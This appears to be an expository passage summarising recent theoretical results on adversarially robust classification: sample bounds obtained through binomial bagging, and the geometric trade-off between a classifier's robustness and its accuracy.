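Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that if a robust classifier exists, then even in the worst case, finding it from examples does not take far more data than ordinary learning. They consider a class of two-label classifiers with VC dimension V, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible combination. The learner knows which perturbations the adversary may use, but not the distribution of the data.

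If some classifier in the class has no errors under attack, then a number of examples of order

(V + ln(1/q))/η

is enough to reach an error under attack of at most η, except with probability q. If every classifier in the class has some error under attack, η² replaces η, and the learner's error exceeds the lowest in the class by at most η. Both formulas match ordinary learning up to a constant factor, whatever perturbations are allowed. The best earlier bound multiplied V by a second quantity, the dual VC dimension, which can be exponential in V.

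Their method, binomial bagging, takes every subset of the training examples, finds a classifier in the class with the fewest errors under attack on that subset, and combines all these classifiers by vote. If error-free classifiers exist, the proof counts the training examples on which the vote fails when they are left out of its training data. It calls this number k and fixes, for each such example, a perturbed input that the vote misclassifies.

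At least a sixteenth of the classifiers must then be wrong on at least k/5 of these inputs. A classifier is never wrong on a perturbation of an example it was trained on, so any particular pattern of k/5 errors can come only from subsets that omit those k/5 examples, which make up a fraction 2^(−k/5) of all subsets. The number of patterns the class can produce grows no faster than a power of k, so k cannot be large. The proof gives k ≤ 60V. With V = 10 and 60,000 examples, the average error under attack is at most 1%.

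The reduction in examples is partly offset by extra computation. Voting over all subsets is impossible in practice, and the number of subsets sampled at random instead must grow with the dual VC dimension. Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) obtained the same number of examples slightly earlier for the case without errors, using a different form of bagging. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri, it also proves that, for some classes, a method that can use each training run only as a black box needs a number of runs at least on the order of the dual VC dimension. Each run must also find a classifier with the fewest errors under attack, which adversarial training only approximates for neural networks.

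The vote need not belong to the original class. This freedom is essential because earlier work found a class with V = 1 for which no learner that must output a function from the class can succeed.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* showed that robust learning needs more examples for particular distributions, such as two Gaussian clouds. This is compatible with the new theorem because an easy distribution may require far fewer examples for ordinary learning than the worst-case formula gives, and requiring robustness can remove that advantage. The theorem also compares the learner only with the best classifier in the class. If the data allow no robust classifier, as with uniform bit strings and a large budget, more examples will not produce one. The theorem uses the corrupted-instance test, so it does not contradict the impossibility result of Gourdeau and colleagues,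 which applies to the error-region test.

### How much accuracy a robust classifier gives up

The most robust classifier usually differs from the most accurate one. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds the difference when the learner may choose any region of space as the set of inputs with label 1. The paper uses the Hausdorff distance, within a bounded part of the space, between the region with the lowest ordinary error and the region with the lowest error under attack. This distance is the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other region.

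This distance is at most a constant times ε if the boundary of the most accurate region is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if the boundary may have corners. The theorem assumes that the densities of the two classes vary continuously and that their difference grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

A shorter boundary makes a classifier more robust because inputs within ε of the boundary are vulnerable. Suppose the most accurate region has a sharp corner, and the classifier rounds it off at a scale r. This shortens the boundary by order r, which reduces the error under attack by order εr. It also mislabels a small area near the tip, which adds error of order r³. The two effects balance when r is of order √ε. For a disc, the same trade-off shrinks the radius by order ε. Morris and colleagues use these two examples to argue that their rates are the best possible,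 but the calculations are heuristic and compare only a few shapes.

The distance measures how far apart the regions are, not the percentage of wrong answers. The loss of ordinary accuracy is smaller, because the regions disagree only near the boundary, where both labels are almost equally likely. If the densities also change at a limited rate there, a strip of width w adds an error of order w². The loss is then at most of order ε² for a smooth boundary and ε for one with corners. Accuracy under attack falls by more, since correctly classified inputs near the boundary remain vulnerable.

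Nakkiran earlier described a problem on which no linear classifier can be both robust and accurate, and attributed this to the simplicity of linear classifiers. The new theorem supports that explanation for small budgets. However, its constants depend on the distribution and typically grow with the dimension, so it cannot be used to predict how much accuracy a particular image classifier has to lose. The theorem still improves greatly on an earlier bound of order ε^(1/(d+2)). For ε = 0.01 and d = 3,072, that expression is 0.998, which makes the earlier bound practically useless.

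With finite data, the same rates hold with high probability, but the number of examples required grows exponentially with the dimension. Ignoring constants and logarithms, in ten dimensions with a budget of 0.1, a boundary with corners requires about 10¹⁵ examples, and the better rate for a smooth boundary requires somewhat more than 10²⁰, though Morris and colleagues expect that about 10¹⁰ would be enough for the smooth boundary. The much smaller counts of Hanneke and Shaeiri do not apply here, because the class of all possible regions has an infinite VC dimension.
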